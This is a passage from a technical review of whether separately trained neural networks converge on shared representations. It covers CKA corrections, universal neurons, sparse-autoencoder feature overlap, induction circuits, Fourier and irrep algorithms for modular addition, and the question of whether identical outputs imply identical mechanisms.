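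*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that part of this trend could be an artefact of model size. CKA has a positive expected value even for unrelated representations, and this value grows with the ratio of dimensions to inputs. Researchers also tend to report the best match among all pairs of layers, which gives deeper models more chances of a high score.

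To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images and recorded the best score each time. The score that only 5 per cent of shuffles exceed becomes the new zero:

corrected score = (observed score − threshold) / (maximum score − threshold)

The correction sets scores below the threshold to zero and rescales the rest. With a threshold of 0.4 and a maximum of 1, a raw score of 0.5 becomes 0.17. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correction lowered the correlation between language ability and CKA from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation between language ability and nearest-neighbour agreement stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between them or the overall geometry. A correlation of 0.45 is not negligible, though they find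 no systematic rise in corrected CKA with model size.

Among 1,024 images, an image's ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 per cent, so two models may agree on its neighbours simply because both put cars near other cars. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) searched a much larger collection, where each image has closer neighbours.

| Comparison | Collection | Agreement on ten neighbours |
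|---|---|---|
| Image and text models | 1,024 pairs | 0.135 |
| Image and text models | 15 million pairs | 0.008 |
| Two image models or two text models | 1 million and 15 million pairs | 0.35 to 0.62 |

When Koepke and colleagues compared each item's nearest 1 per cent of neighbours instead of its nearest ten, agreement between image and text models stayed stable as the collection grew. They therefore argue that the two kinds of model share broad categories but arrange the items within a category differently, and that the agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction is of this coarse kind. The two papers' measurements are compatible, but calling agreement about the nearest 1 per cent "local" seems too generous. Longer captions increased agreement only up to 100 to 250 words.

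*Dogs aren't Cars* makes a related criticism of CKA. If the test images span many categories, agreement about the categories dominates the score and hides disagreement about individual images. Among the vision models it tested, those with the lowest capacity had the highest CKA with one another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more capable models converge.

Researchers also disagree about whether agreement keeps rising with ability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the Wikipedia images and found that agreement levelled off among recent models when they measured ability by reasoning and knowledge tests. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend depends on the captions. Across 21 language models, scores on the knowledge test MMLU correlated with image–text agreement at 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions and 0.66 on detailed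 captions written by people. Shortening the detailed captions to a tenth of their length only reduced the correlation to 0.59, so the difference seems to come from how clean and informative they are. Scores on an arithmetic test showed no significant correlation with agreement. This study also used 1,024 images at a time, so the objection about coarse neighbours still applies.

It also measured the agreement between every pair of layers. On the Wikipedia data, the best image–text score was 0.143, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The last layer never gave the best match in these comparisons.

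A caption mentions only part of what an image shows, and this adds noise. Kutlu (2026), in *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations*, uses several captions of each scene to estimate how much the noise lowers CKA:

observed CKA = CKA between average representations × image reliability × text reliability

Reliability is 1 if every caption of a scene produces the same activations. Suppose one language model has an underlying CKA of 0.4 with a vision model and a text reliability of 0.5, while a second has an underlying CKA of 0.3 and a text reliability of 0.9. If the image reliability is 1, their observed scores are 0.20 and 0.27, so the second model looks better aligned even though its underlying CKA is lower.

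Kutlu found a reversal of this kind among 16 language models. With single captions, a sentence encoder with 22 million parameters aligned better with the vision model than any 7-billion-parameter model. After the correction, the encoder fell behind the Pythia models on a set of video clips. Larger Pythia models had lower raw alignment, largely because their activations varied more between captions of the same scene. The method predicted to within 0.004 how alignment would grow as more captions were averaged, so the noise estimates seem sound. However, the corrected score measures agreement with the average caption that people would write, not with the scene itself.

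The output theorem does not apply to agreement between image and text models, because the models share neither inputs nor outputs. The hypothesis therefore needs separate evidence and explanations.

### Individual neurons

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) looked for individual neurons that different models share. The researchers ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and correlated every neuron with every neuron in the other models. Only 1 to 5 per cent of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently had a counterpart that responded to the same inputs.

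Most of the universal neurons had a clear interpretation and belonged to a few families. Some switch off particular attention heads, some make the model's next-token prediction more or less certain, and others raise or lower the probability of a particular set of tokens.

In a wide layer, some neuron will always correlate by chance with a given neuron in another model. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) therefore uses a neuron's correlation with random mixtures of the other model's neurons as a baseline. It counts a neuron as universal if its correlation exceeds the baseline by more than 0.5. More neurons would count as universal under a lower threshold, so the share of 1 to 5 per cent does not measure how much of the computation two models share.

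Even so, the figure is low given the prediction in *Contravariance Theory* that minimal transformers share the axes inside their MLPs. GPT-2 may be far from minimal, or models trained from different seeds may not be close enough to linear alignment for the prediction to hold. The output theorem does not cover these neurons, which lie below the output embedding.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

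A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for cleaner features. The number of features that two models appear to share then depends on the autoencoders as well as the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025) measured the autoencoders' contribution in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same MLP layer of Pythia-160M, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and varied only the autoencoders' starting weights.

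An autoencoder has two vectors for each feature, one that detects it in the activations and one that adds it to the reconstruction. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders to make the detecting vectors as similar as possible overall, then paired them again to do the same for the reconstructing vectors. They counted a feature as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

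By this standard, the two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their 32,768 features. Larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. With nine autoencoders trained on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in any one autoencoder still appeared in none of the others. Many of these unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

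All of this variation comes from the autoencoders, because there was only one language model. Suppose we train one autoencoder on each of two language models, and the two autoencoders share 40 per cent of their features. The models may differ, but two autoencoders trained on a single model might share no more than that. A fair comparison needs the overlap between autoencoders trained on the same model as a baseline. McCann's comparison of Pythia seeds avoided this problem by applying one autoencoder to all the models, so its partial feature correlations reflect the models and the fitted rotations, not differences between autoencoders.

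How much structure autoencoders share also depends on how they are trained. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with longer training, smaller autoencoders and an older design that penalises the total activation. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. The share of features that strictly matched the reference was only 2 per cent after training on 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction quality was already close to the reference's after 5 million tokens, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features are reproducible.

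Two autoencoders may also describe the same part of activation space in different coordinates. If activations are spread evenly over a plane, any two perpendicular directions in it give an equally good reconstruction. Ghosh and colleagues cite two results that fit this explanation. Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by autoencoder features are similar even across different language models, and Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change with the seed lie in small subspaces that stay the same across seeds.

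The output theorem does not apply to autoencoders, because they reconstruct activations instead of assigning probabilities to a list of outputs. Even if two language models have the same activations up to a linear map, autoencoders trained on those activations can learn different features, as Paulo and Belrose's did when trained on identical activations.

### Induction heads and other circuits

The best-studied circuit in language models completes repeated patterns. If a text contains the tokens A B and later another A, the circuit makes the model more likely to predict B next. In its usual form, a head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it. At the second A, a head in a later layer, called an induction head, attends to the position marked with A and copies the token there, which is B. Olsson and colleagues (2022) identified induction heads by their attention and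 copying patterns, and linked their appearance during training to a sudden improvement in the models' ability to use earlier text.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) tested whether the circuit recurs in models from 51 million to 7 billion parameters, including Pythia, OLMo and a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In the larger models, Xu counted a head as part of the circuit if its attention from the second A to B was at least 50 times what evenly spread attention would give. Xu then disabled these heads and, as a control, the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

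Every model had a circuit of three to six heads that was necessary for the task, meaning that disabling it did much more damage than disabling the control heads. Circuits count as the same here if they share an attention pattern and causal role, even if their heads are in different layers and have dissimilar weights. The evidence is weaker for the largest models, which did poorly on the main test, a task using random tokens. Their baseline scores were only 4.05 per cent for Pythia 1B, 1.00 per cent for OLMo 1B and 4.80 per cent for the mixture-of-experts model.

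To compare seeds, Xu trained the smallest model six times on simple stories and a task that required recalling a code word given earlier in the text. All six copies learned the task, but each used different heads. In one copy, disabling four heads in the first layer reduced accuracy from about 96 to 20 per cent, while disabling four others in that layer had no effect. Some of the difference between seeds is only in how the heads are numbered, but a difference in which layer they are in, or in how many heads are used, would be real.

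Models seem to vary more in how they solve more complicated tasks. In indirect object identification, for example, a model must complete "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In a companion paper, Xu reports that models from different families rely mainly on different attention patterns for this task. This favours weak universality over strong, at least for tasks that combine several steps.

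The output theorem does not determine any of these circuits, and models from different families have different outputs anyway. For Xu's six seeds, similar answers on the code-word task require information to move from the code word to the question, and only attention can move it there in a transformer. The similar answers do not determine which attention heads move the information or in how many steps.

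## What varies between seeds on modular addition and group tasks

Xu's six seeds learned the same recall task with different attention heads, but nobody can list every circuit that could perform it. For some algebraic tasks, researchers know the main family of solutions that small networks learn, so they can identify which of those solutions each seed produces. The best-studied of these tasks is modular addition, in which the network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and n − 1 and must output the remainder of a + b after division by n. Modulo 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2.

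### Addition as rotation

In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. It places the numbers around a circle, so that adding becomes rotating, as on a clock face. It can do this at several frequencies. At frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/n, so the numbers from 0 to n − 1 wind around the circle k times. The algorithm has three steps:

1. The token embedding turns a into cos(2πka/n) and sin(2πka/n), and b into the same functions of b.
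2. The attention layer and MLP combine these into cos(2πk(a + b)/n) and sin(2πk(a + b)/n), using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. The unembedding holds cos(2πkc/n) and sin(2πkc/n) for each possible answer c. The inner product gives the logit cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), which reaches its maximum of 1 at the correct answer.

Frequencies k and n − k are equivalent, so a prime modulus such as 113 has 56 different frequencies. Trained networks usually add up the logits from several of them. *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit* (Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid, 2026) reports that the network Nanda and colleagues studied uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

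Networks trained from other seeds use other frequencies. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 transformers to add modulo 59, where 29 frequencies are available. Most used three to five, and across the transformers all 29 were used about equally often.

### Two networks that add modulo 7

Suppose one network uses only frequency 1 and another uses only frequency 2. Each answer's logit then depends on its distance around the circle from the correct answer:

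| Distance from the correct answer | Logit at frequency 1 | Logit at frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 |
| 2 | −0.22 | −0.90 |
| 3 | −0.90 | 0.62 |

For 5 + 4, both networks output 2. The next-highest-scoring answers are 1 and 3 in the frequency-1 network, but 5 and 6 in the frequency-2 network.

Write e_s for a network's output embedding when the inputs add up to s. It is (cos(2πs/7), sin(2πs/7)) at frequency 1 and (cos(4πs/7), sin(4πs/7)) at frequency 2, which gives

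frequency 1: e₁ + e₆ = 1.25 e₀
frequency 2: e₁ + e₆ = −0.45 e₀

A linear map would preserve this kind of relation, so no linear map can turn one network's embeddings into the other's. No linear map can even approximate the conversion, because the two sets of embeddings are uncorrelated across the 49 possible inputs. Linear regression therefore explains none of the variance, and linear CKA is zero.

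These networks don't contradict the output theorem, because it assumes equal probabilities and theirs differ. On 5 + 4, the frequency-1 network gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.21, while the frequency-2 network gives it 0.09. Training is unlikely to remove this difference, because the data specify only the correct answer. Both networks have a loss of 1.18. Multiplying their logits by 10 cuts both losses to 0.045, and multiplying by 50 cuts them to about 0.00000001, but the embeddings remain unrelated. This is a natural example of a small KL divergence with dissimilar embeddings, similar to the reordered spokes in Nielsen and colleagues' construction.

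The same mismatch should be common between real seeds. If two networks each pick four of the 29 frequencies modulo 59 at random, they have a 53 per cent chance of sharing none. If they also weight their frequencies equally and their output embeddings contain nothing else, linear regression will explain about 14 per cent of the variance on average. Linear maps fit separately trained Pythia models much better. One likely reason is that text often has several plausible next tokens, so training on text also constrains the probabilities of the alternatives.

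### Irreps of other groups

Modular addition is a special case of composition in a group. A group is a set with an associative rule for combining any two elements, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for each element that undoes it. The numbers modulo n form the cyclic group C_n. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form the group S₅, where combining two elements means performing one rearrangement after the other.

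An irrep, or irreducible representation, assigns a matrix ρ(g) to every element g so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and does not split into smaller representations. For C_n, the frequencies correspond to irreps made of rotation matrices. Chughtai and colleagues used this to extend the Fourier algorithm to any finite group:

1. The embeddings turn a and b into ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The MLP multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
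3. The unembedding holds ρ(c⁻¹) for each answer c, and the logit is the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹) = ρ(abc⁻¹).

The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace of ρ(abc⁻¹) is largest when ρ(abc⁻¹) is the identity matrix, which it is when c = ab. For the rotation matrices of C_n, the trace is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), the same as the earlier logit apart from the factor of 2.

S₅ has six irreps besides the trivial one, which assigns 1 to everything. The one-dimensional sign irrep assigns 1 to rearrangements made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, so it can only narrow the answer down to half the group. In the four-dimensional standard irrep, the trace is the number of objects that stay in place, minus one, so the correct answer gets 4 and an answer one swap away gets 2. The other four are a sign-flipped version of the standard irrep, two five-dimensional irreps and one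 six-dimensional irrep.

Chughtai and colleagues analysed one S₅ network in detail. Of its 128 neurons, 119 used the standard irrep, 7 used the sign irrep and 2 were never active. The ρ(ab) term accounted for only 11 per cent of the variance in the standard neurons' activations, but removing it raised the loss from 0.000002 to 7.55. Removing the ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms had no effect.

They then trained MLPs and transformers on seven groups, with four seeds for each combination of architecture and group. The groups were C₁₁₃, C₁₁₈, S₅, S₆, the even rearrangements of five objects (A₅), and the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides. On average, the irreps a network used explained 93 to 100 per cent of the variance in its embedding and output weights.

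The irreps a network used depended on the seed. Among 50 MLPs trained on S₅, the sign and standard irreps were the most common. The sign-flipped standard irrep and the two five-dimensional ones appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and no network learned the six-dimensional one. Most networks used two irreps, typically sign and standard, but some used more. Transformers consistently used fewer irreps than MLPs, despite having more parameters.

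A bias toward simplicity explains only part of this. Networks consistently learned the sign irrep first, but many learned five-dimensional irreps when a four-dimensional one would have been enough. Networks also learned the standard irrep more often than its sign-flipped version, even though the sign-flipped version performs better for weights of the same total size. Its highest trace for a wrong answer is 1 instead of 2, so the correct answer stands out more.

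Chughtai and colleagues concluded that their results support weak but not strong universality. Every network used a circuit from the same family, but the seed affected which one. The modulo-7 argument also applies here, because the matrix entries of different irreps are uncorrelated across the group. If two networks follow the algorithm exactly and have no irreps in common, no linear map relates their output embeddings.

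### Clock and Pizza

Networks that use the same frequency may still compute the sum in different ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared transformers that had ordinary attention with others whose attention was constant, giving every position the same weight. They called the algorithm found by Nanda and colleagues the Clock. It has to multiply cosines and sines of a by those of b, which ordinary attention can do. Constant attention can only add the two embeddings together before the MLP. Zhong and colleagues found that those networks used another algorithm, the Pizza:

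1. Place a and b on the circle, as in the Clock.
2. Take the midpoint between them. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the centre.
3. Double the midpoint's angle, so that the two halves of the line coincide. ReLU units can do this approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t.
4. Compare the result with each answer c, which gives the logit |cos(πk(a − b)/n)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n).

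Take the pairs (1, 1) and (5, 4) modulo 7, which both have the sum 2. At frequency 1, their midpoints lie at 51 and 231 degrees, directly opposite each other. Doubling either angle gives 103 degrees, the position of the number 2. The Pizza's logit for the correct answer depends on the difference between the inputs, while the Clock's does not:

| Inputs | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 |
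|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5, 4 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 2, 0 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| 3, 6 | 1 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

At frequency 1, the numbers 3 and 6 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre and its angle is easily lost in noise. At frequency 2 they are close together, so their midpoint is far from the centre and its angle is clearer. In one constant-attention network, Zhong and colleagues found that the strongest circle alone gave 33 per cent accuracy, while three circles together gave 91 per cent.

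Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the Pizza and Clock algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity measures how similarly the logits respond to small changes in the two embeddings. It was 0.99 for their main constant-attention network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. Distance irrelevance is low if the correct logit depends strongly on a − b. It was 0.17 for the constant-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they mixed the two kinds of attention, networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose, and wider networks switched at a higher share. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers had clearly circular embeddings. Others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain the algorithms those networks used.

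### Whether Clock and Pizza are really different

Later work has blurred the distinction between the Clock and the Pizza. Yip and colleagues studied a constant-attention network, which should use the Pizza, but the Clock formula explained 98 per cent of the variance in its logits and the Pizza formula only 86. To find out why, they split ReLU(z) into z/2 and |z|/2. The absolute-value part followed the Pizza formula almost perfectly, but most neurons also responded weakly to twice their main frequency, which raised the correct logit where the Pizza is weakest. Zhong and colleagues had found a much better fit to the Pizza formula, but they had isolated one circle at a time, which removes this correction.

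Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that networks with ordinary attention don't learn the Clock representation in practice. They model a first-layer neuron's preactivation as

cos(2πka/n + φ) + cos(2πkb/n + φ′)

If the phases φ and φ′ are equal in every neuron, the preactivations at one frequency form a disc, which is the Pizza's set of midpoints. If the phases are independent, the preactivations form a torus (the surface of a doughnut), which keeps a and b separate. Neither shape is the Clock's circle. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues had released as examples of Clock and Pizza, two directions explained more than 99 per cent of the variance at one frequency, so both types of network contained the disc. An MLP that received the two embeddings side by side formed a torus.

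This is good evidence that the two kinds of transformer give their MLPs similar inputs. It doesn't show that the networks are equivalent, because gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance depend on the whole path from embeddings to logits.

Even the network that Nanda and colleagues studied departs from the ideal Clock. Fuentes and colleagues moved its embeddings continuously between and beyond their trained positions and measured the MLP's response at each of the five frequencies. Exact multiplication would turn a tiny circle of inputs into a circle of outputs. The MLP typically produced ellipses about 1.9 to 2.6 times as long as they were wide, and at 1 to 21 per cent of the points it also reversed the circle's orientation. The network still adds all 12,769 pairs correctly, so perfect performance leaves much of the MLP's behaviour undetermined on inputs that never occur.

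### The approximate Chinese remainder account

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues propose that all these networks carry out one abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 14 has remainder 2 modulo 3, it is 2, 5, 8, 11 or 14. If it also has remainder 4 modulo 5, it must be 14. All the numbers with a given remainder form a coset. Modulo 15, a neuron with frequency 5 can detect cosets, because cos(2π · 5a/15) = cos(2πa/3) depends only on a's remainder modulo 3.

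A prime modulus can't be split this way, so McCracken and colleagues introduce approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle at a given frequency. In the modulo-7 example, suppose the correct answer is 0. Frequency 1 gives positive logits to 6, 0 and 1, and frequency 2 gives them to 3, 0 and 4, so only 0 gets positive logits from both.

Their evidence comes from MLPs and transformers with one to four layers, trained with many moduli and settings. In the first layer of every architecture, most neurons closely fitted the sum of one wave in a and one in b. In MLPs, replacing the neurons in every layer with these fitted sums preserved perfect accuracy. Later transformer layers also needed waves in a + b. The number of frequencies grew with the logarithm of the modulus n, which is consistent with the Chinese remainder theorem, since n has at most log₂ n prime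 factors. The integers modulo 66 do have exact cosets, and networks trained on that modulus preferred the frequencies that detect them.

The account shows that the same abstract algorithm describes both Clock and Pizza networks. But the algorithm starts with a random set of frequencies, so it doesn't specify which frequencies a network uses, and these vary between seeds. The account therefore supports weak universality, as Chughtai and colleagues' results do. Whether two networks that share such an abstract description have the same mechanism depends on the criterion for sameness, which the next section discusses.

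### Cosets or irreps

Researchers disagree about whether networks also use cosets for other groups. In S₅, the 24 rearrangements that move object 1 to place 5 form a coset. If b moves object 1 to place 3, and a moves whatever is in place 3 to place 5, then performing b and then a moves object 1 to place 5. A network can identify the answer from a few such facts without multiplying matrices. According to McCracken and colleagues, in 2024 Stander and colleagues reverse-engineered networks trained under the same conditions as Chughtai and colleagues' permutation networks, and concluded that the networks use coset circuits instead of multiplying irrep matrices. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that exact or approximate cosets will explain what networks learn on every group, but they tested only cyclic groups.

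The two accounts overlap. We can write a rearrangement of five objects as a 5 × 5 table with a 1 in row i, column j wherever object j goes to place i. The standard irrep contains the same information as this table, and a single entry in the table shows whether the rearrangement belongs to the coset above. A network that detects such cosets will therefore also have weights that the standard irrep explains, so explained variance can't be used to distinguish the accounts, which differ over what the neurons do with the information.

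*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) brings the accounts closer still with a proof about a network that has one hidden layer, a separate input for each group element, and units that square their input. The proof assumes training on the complete composition table and uses an approximation to the loss that is accurate while the logits are small. From random initial weights, with probability one, every neuron ends up with a single irrep and its mirror-image partner. Each neuron also reduces the irrep's matrix ρ(g) to one number, vᵀρ(g)u, for some vectors u and v.

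With the standard irrep of S₅ and suitable u and v, this number is 0.8 for rearrangements in the coset above and −0.2 for all others. A coset detector is therefore a special case of the neurons that the theorem predicts. But the theorem doesn't predict these particular vectors, and it doesn't cover ReLU units, which may be more likely to learn them.

### When networks use all the frequencies

Some networks use every available frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an MLP with 512 hidden neurons that used all 11 frequencies for addition modulo 23. McCracken and colleagues found that MLPs with one hidden layer and a separate input for each number generally use all the frequencies. Adding a trainable embedding or another hidden layer reduced the number to a handful.

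Using more frequencies increases the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the highest wrong one. Modulo 7, with the logits averaged over the frequencies used:

| Frequencies used | Margin |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.80 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1.17 |

With all three frequencies, every wrong answer gets the same logit. Morwani and colleagues proved that a solution using every frequency has the largest possible margin, though their proof uses a non-standard measure of weight size.

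A few frequencies are often enough, however. McCracken and colleagues prove that m random frequencies give a margin of more than δm with probability at least ρ if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

Four frequencies are enough for a 50% chance of a margin above a tenth of the maximum logit when the modulus is 59, and eight are enough when the modulus is 100 times larger.

The width of a network also affects how many frequencies it uses. For cyclic groups of odd order, the June proof shows that each neuron is equally likely to settle on any frequency, independently of the others. A network with 16 neurons would miss an average of 2.4 of the 11 frequencies modulo 23, while one with 512 would almost certainly use them all. Modulo 113, a network with 512 neurons would have about a 0.5% chance of missing any of the 56 frequencies. But the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied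 has 512 MLP neurons and uses five frequencies, so its width can't explain why it uses so few.

The trainable embedding is a more likely cause, though McCracken and colleagues don't know why it has this effect. Perhaps it is because all the neurons read from the same embedding, so a frequency that grows early there becomes stronger for every neuron at once. In the network covered by the June proof, each neuron has its own input weights.

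When a network uses all the frequencies, the seed matters much less. He and colleagues show that, in the limit of infinite width, the logits are proportional to a fixed pattern, with 2 units for a + b and 1 unit each for 2a and 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, the answer 2 gets 2 units, 3 (2a) and 1 (2b) get 1 unit each, and the rest get none. With any seed, the network approaches this pattern as its width grows, so two networks whose logits have the same overall scale approach the same output probabilities. When the probabilities are equal, the output theorem applies, and the parts of the two networks' output embeddings that affect the logits agree up to a linear map.

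### How the initial weights select a frequency

At the start of training, a neuron's random weights contain a little of every frequency. An earlier paper by He and colleagues describes training as a lottery in which the frequency with the largest initial size and the best-aligned phases comes to dominate the neuron. Phases are aligned when the phase of the neuron's output weights equals the sum of its two input phases.

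The lottery works because the gradient for one layer's share of a frequency is proportional to the product of the other layers' shares. If the phases are aligned and all the shares have size α, α grows at a rate proportional to α², apart from a shrinking effect that is the same for every frequency. A frequency with α = 0.3 therefore grows by 30 per cent in the time that one with α = 0.2 grows by 20 per cent, and its lead keeps widening. The June proof shows that the largest frequency wins if the phases start out aligned, and that the phases align if the neuron has only one frequency. It doesn't give the outcome when competition between frequencies and phase alignment happen together.

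The complete addition table for a prime modulus doesn't favour any frequency. Multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant k preserves all the sums, since a + b = c implies ka + kb = kc, but it exchanges the frequencies. If the initial weights are drawn the same way for every number, each frequency must be equally likely to be learned, which fits the even spread that Yip and colleagues found. Modulo 66, no relabelling of this kind can exchange a frequency that detects exact cosets with one that doesn't, so one type can be learned more often than the other.

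This argument doesn't explain why networks learn Fourier frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that an existing analysis starts from the Fourier basis. The paper instead tries to derive the frequencies from the statistics of the training data, by working out which of those statistics enter the largest gradient terms in a small network with a trainable embedding.

In S₅, no relabelling can exchange irreps of different dimensions, so some can be more common than others. He et al. found that higher-dimensional irreps start with an advantage, because a d-dimensional irrep has d² matrix entries, and those with more entries typically get a larger share of the random initial weights. In their networks trained on S₄, the group of rearrangements of four objects, more neurons converged to the higher-dimensional irreps.

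The popularity of the one-dimensional sign irrep among Chughtai and colleagues' networks need not conflict with this result, because they counted the networks that used each irrep, not the neurons. In the network they studied in detail, the sign irrep had only 7 neurons and the four-dimensional standard irrep had 119, as He and colleagues' result suggests. The six-dimensional irrep is harder to explain, because it should have had the largest advantage at the start, yet none of the 50 networks learned it. Those networks had ReLU units, trainable embeddings and weight decay, none of which the June proof covers.

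## Whether identical behaviour can hide different mechanisms

Networks that add with different frequencies give the same answers but different probabilities. Whether two networks behave identically therefore depends on how closely one compares them, and it helps to separate four claims:

1. They give the same answers on a test set.
2. They give the same probabilities on a test set.
3. They compute the same function on every possible input.
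4. They use the same algorithm.

Equal benchmark scores don't establish even the first claim, because two networks with 90 per cent accuracy can get different questions wrong. The output theorem requires the second claim, and most of the weight-recovery theorems require the third. Outside the special networks that the weight-recovery theorems cover, none of the first three claims implies the fourth, as ordinary computer programs illustrate.

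### Two sorting procedures and a lookup table

Insertion sort takes numbers one at a time and puts each into its place among those already sorted. Merge sort puts short stretches in order and then merges neighbouring stretches into longer ones. The two procedures return the same list for every input, but they get there by different steps. A lookup table takes no such steps, because it stores the sorted version of every list it covers. Here is how many comparisons between numbers each one makes on a list of eight:

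| Procedure | List already in order | List in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion sort | 7 | 28 |
| Merge sort | 12 | 12 |
| Lookup table | 0 | 0 |

A table for the numbers 1 to 8 needs 40,320 entries, one for each order. Its output matches that of both procedures for every order, but it has no entry for a list of nine numbers.

In "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a much larger table to argue against judging intelligence by behaviour alone. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every typed conversation that could take place within a fixed time. Nobody could build such a machine in practice, but the argument depends only on whether one is possible. In principle, it applies to language models too, because a table could cover their finitely many inputs.

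In *Computation and Cognition* (1984), the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent if they compute the same function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations. One kind of evidence for strong equivalence is how a system's running time varies between inputs, which would distinguish the two sorting procedures. Running time is of little use for an ordinary transformer, which performs the same number of operations on every text of a given length.

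David Marr's *Vision* (1982) distinguishes three levels of description for an information-processing system: what it computes and why, the representations and algorithm it uses, and the physical hardware. Insertion sort and merge sort differ at the second level, whereas doing insertion sort with playing cards instead of on a laptop changes only the third. In a neural network, the boundary between algorithm and implementation is less clear. If every multiplication counts as a step, almost any change to the weights produces a new algorithm, but if only large steps count, Clock and Pizza networks may share one. A claim that two networks use the same algorithm is therefore incomplete without a stated level of detail.

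Two procedures can also produce the same intermediate list but give different results if we change that list and let them continue. Given (4, 1, 2, 3), insertion sort and merge sort both reach (1, 4, 2, 3) partway through. Suppose we then swap the first two numbers back. Insertion sort compares 2 with its neighbour 1, leaves it where it is, and ends with (4, 1, 2, 3). Merge sort compares 2 with 4, the first number in the other half, and ends with (2, 3, 4, 1).

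### Two networks that draw the same skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's position and outputs its colour, so the picture shows the network's output for every pixel. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture.

The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where users bred images by choosing the ones they liked, while an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that generated them. Kumar and colleagues made the second by converting the evolved network to an ordinary layered one, giving it new random weights, and training it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

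The evolved and trained networks produce skulls that look the same. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and different units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, symmetry seems to appear only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patterns. Changing certain single weights in the evolved network opens the mouth or makes one eye wink, while changing single weights in the trained network distorts the skull. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, because it handles one regularity in several places and mixes features that should be independent. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

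The function |x| shows how networks with the same outputs can respond differently to changes in their weights. Two ways to compute it are

k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)) and k₁ · ReLU(x) + k₂ · ReLU(−x)

with k, k₁ and k₂ all equal to 1. Halving k lowers both sides of the graph and keeps it symmetric. Halving k₁ lowers only the right side.

The skull networks are good evidence that nearly identical outputs can come from very different hidden layers. The trained network looks disordered when its units are viewed individually, and Kumar and colleagues found that the disorder remains when they view the activations along their main directions of variation, and when they change the weights along random directions instead of one at a time. This makes it unlikely that a simple rotation of the coordinates would reveal regular features, but it doesn't rule out a regular structure in nonlinear coordinates.

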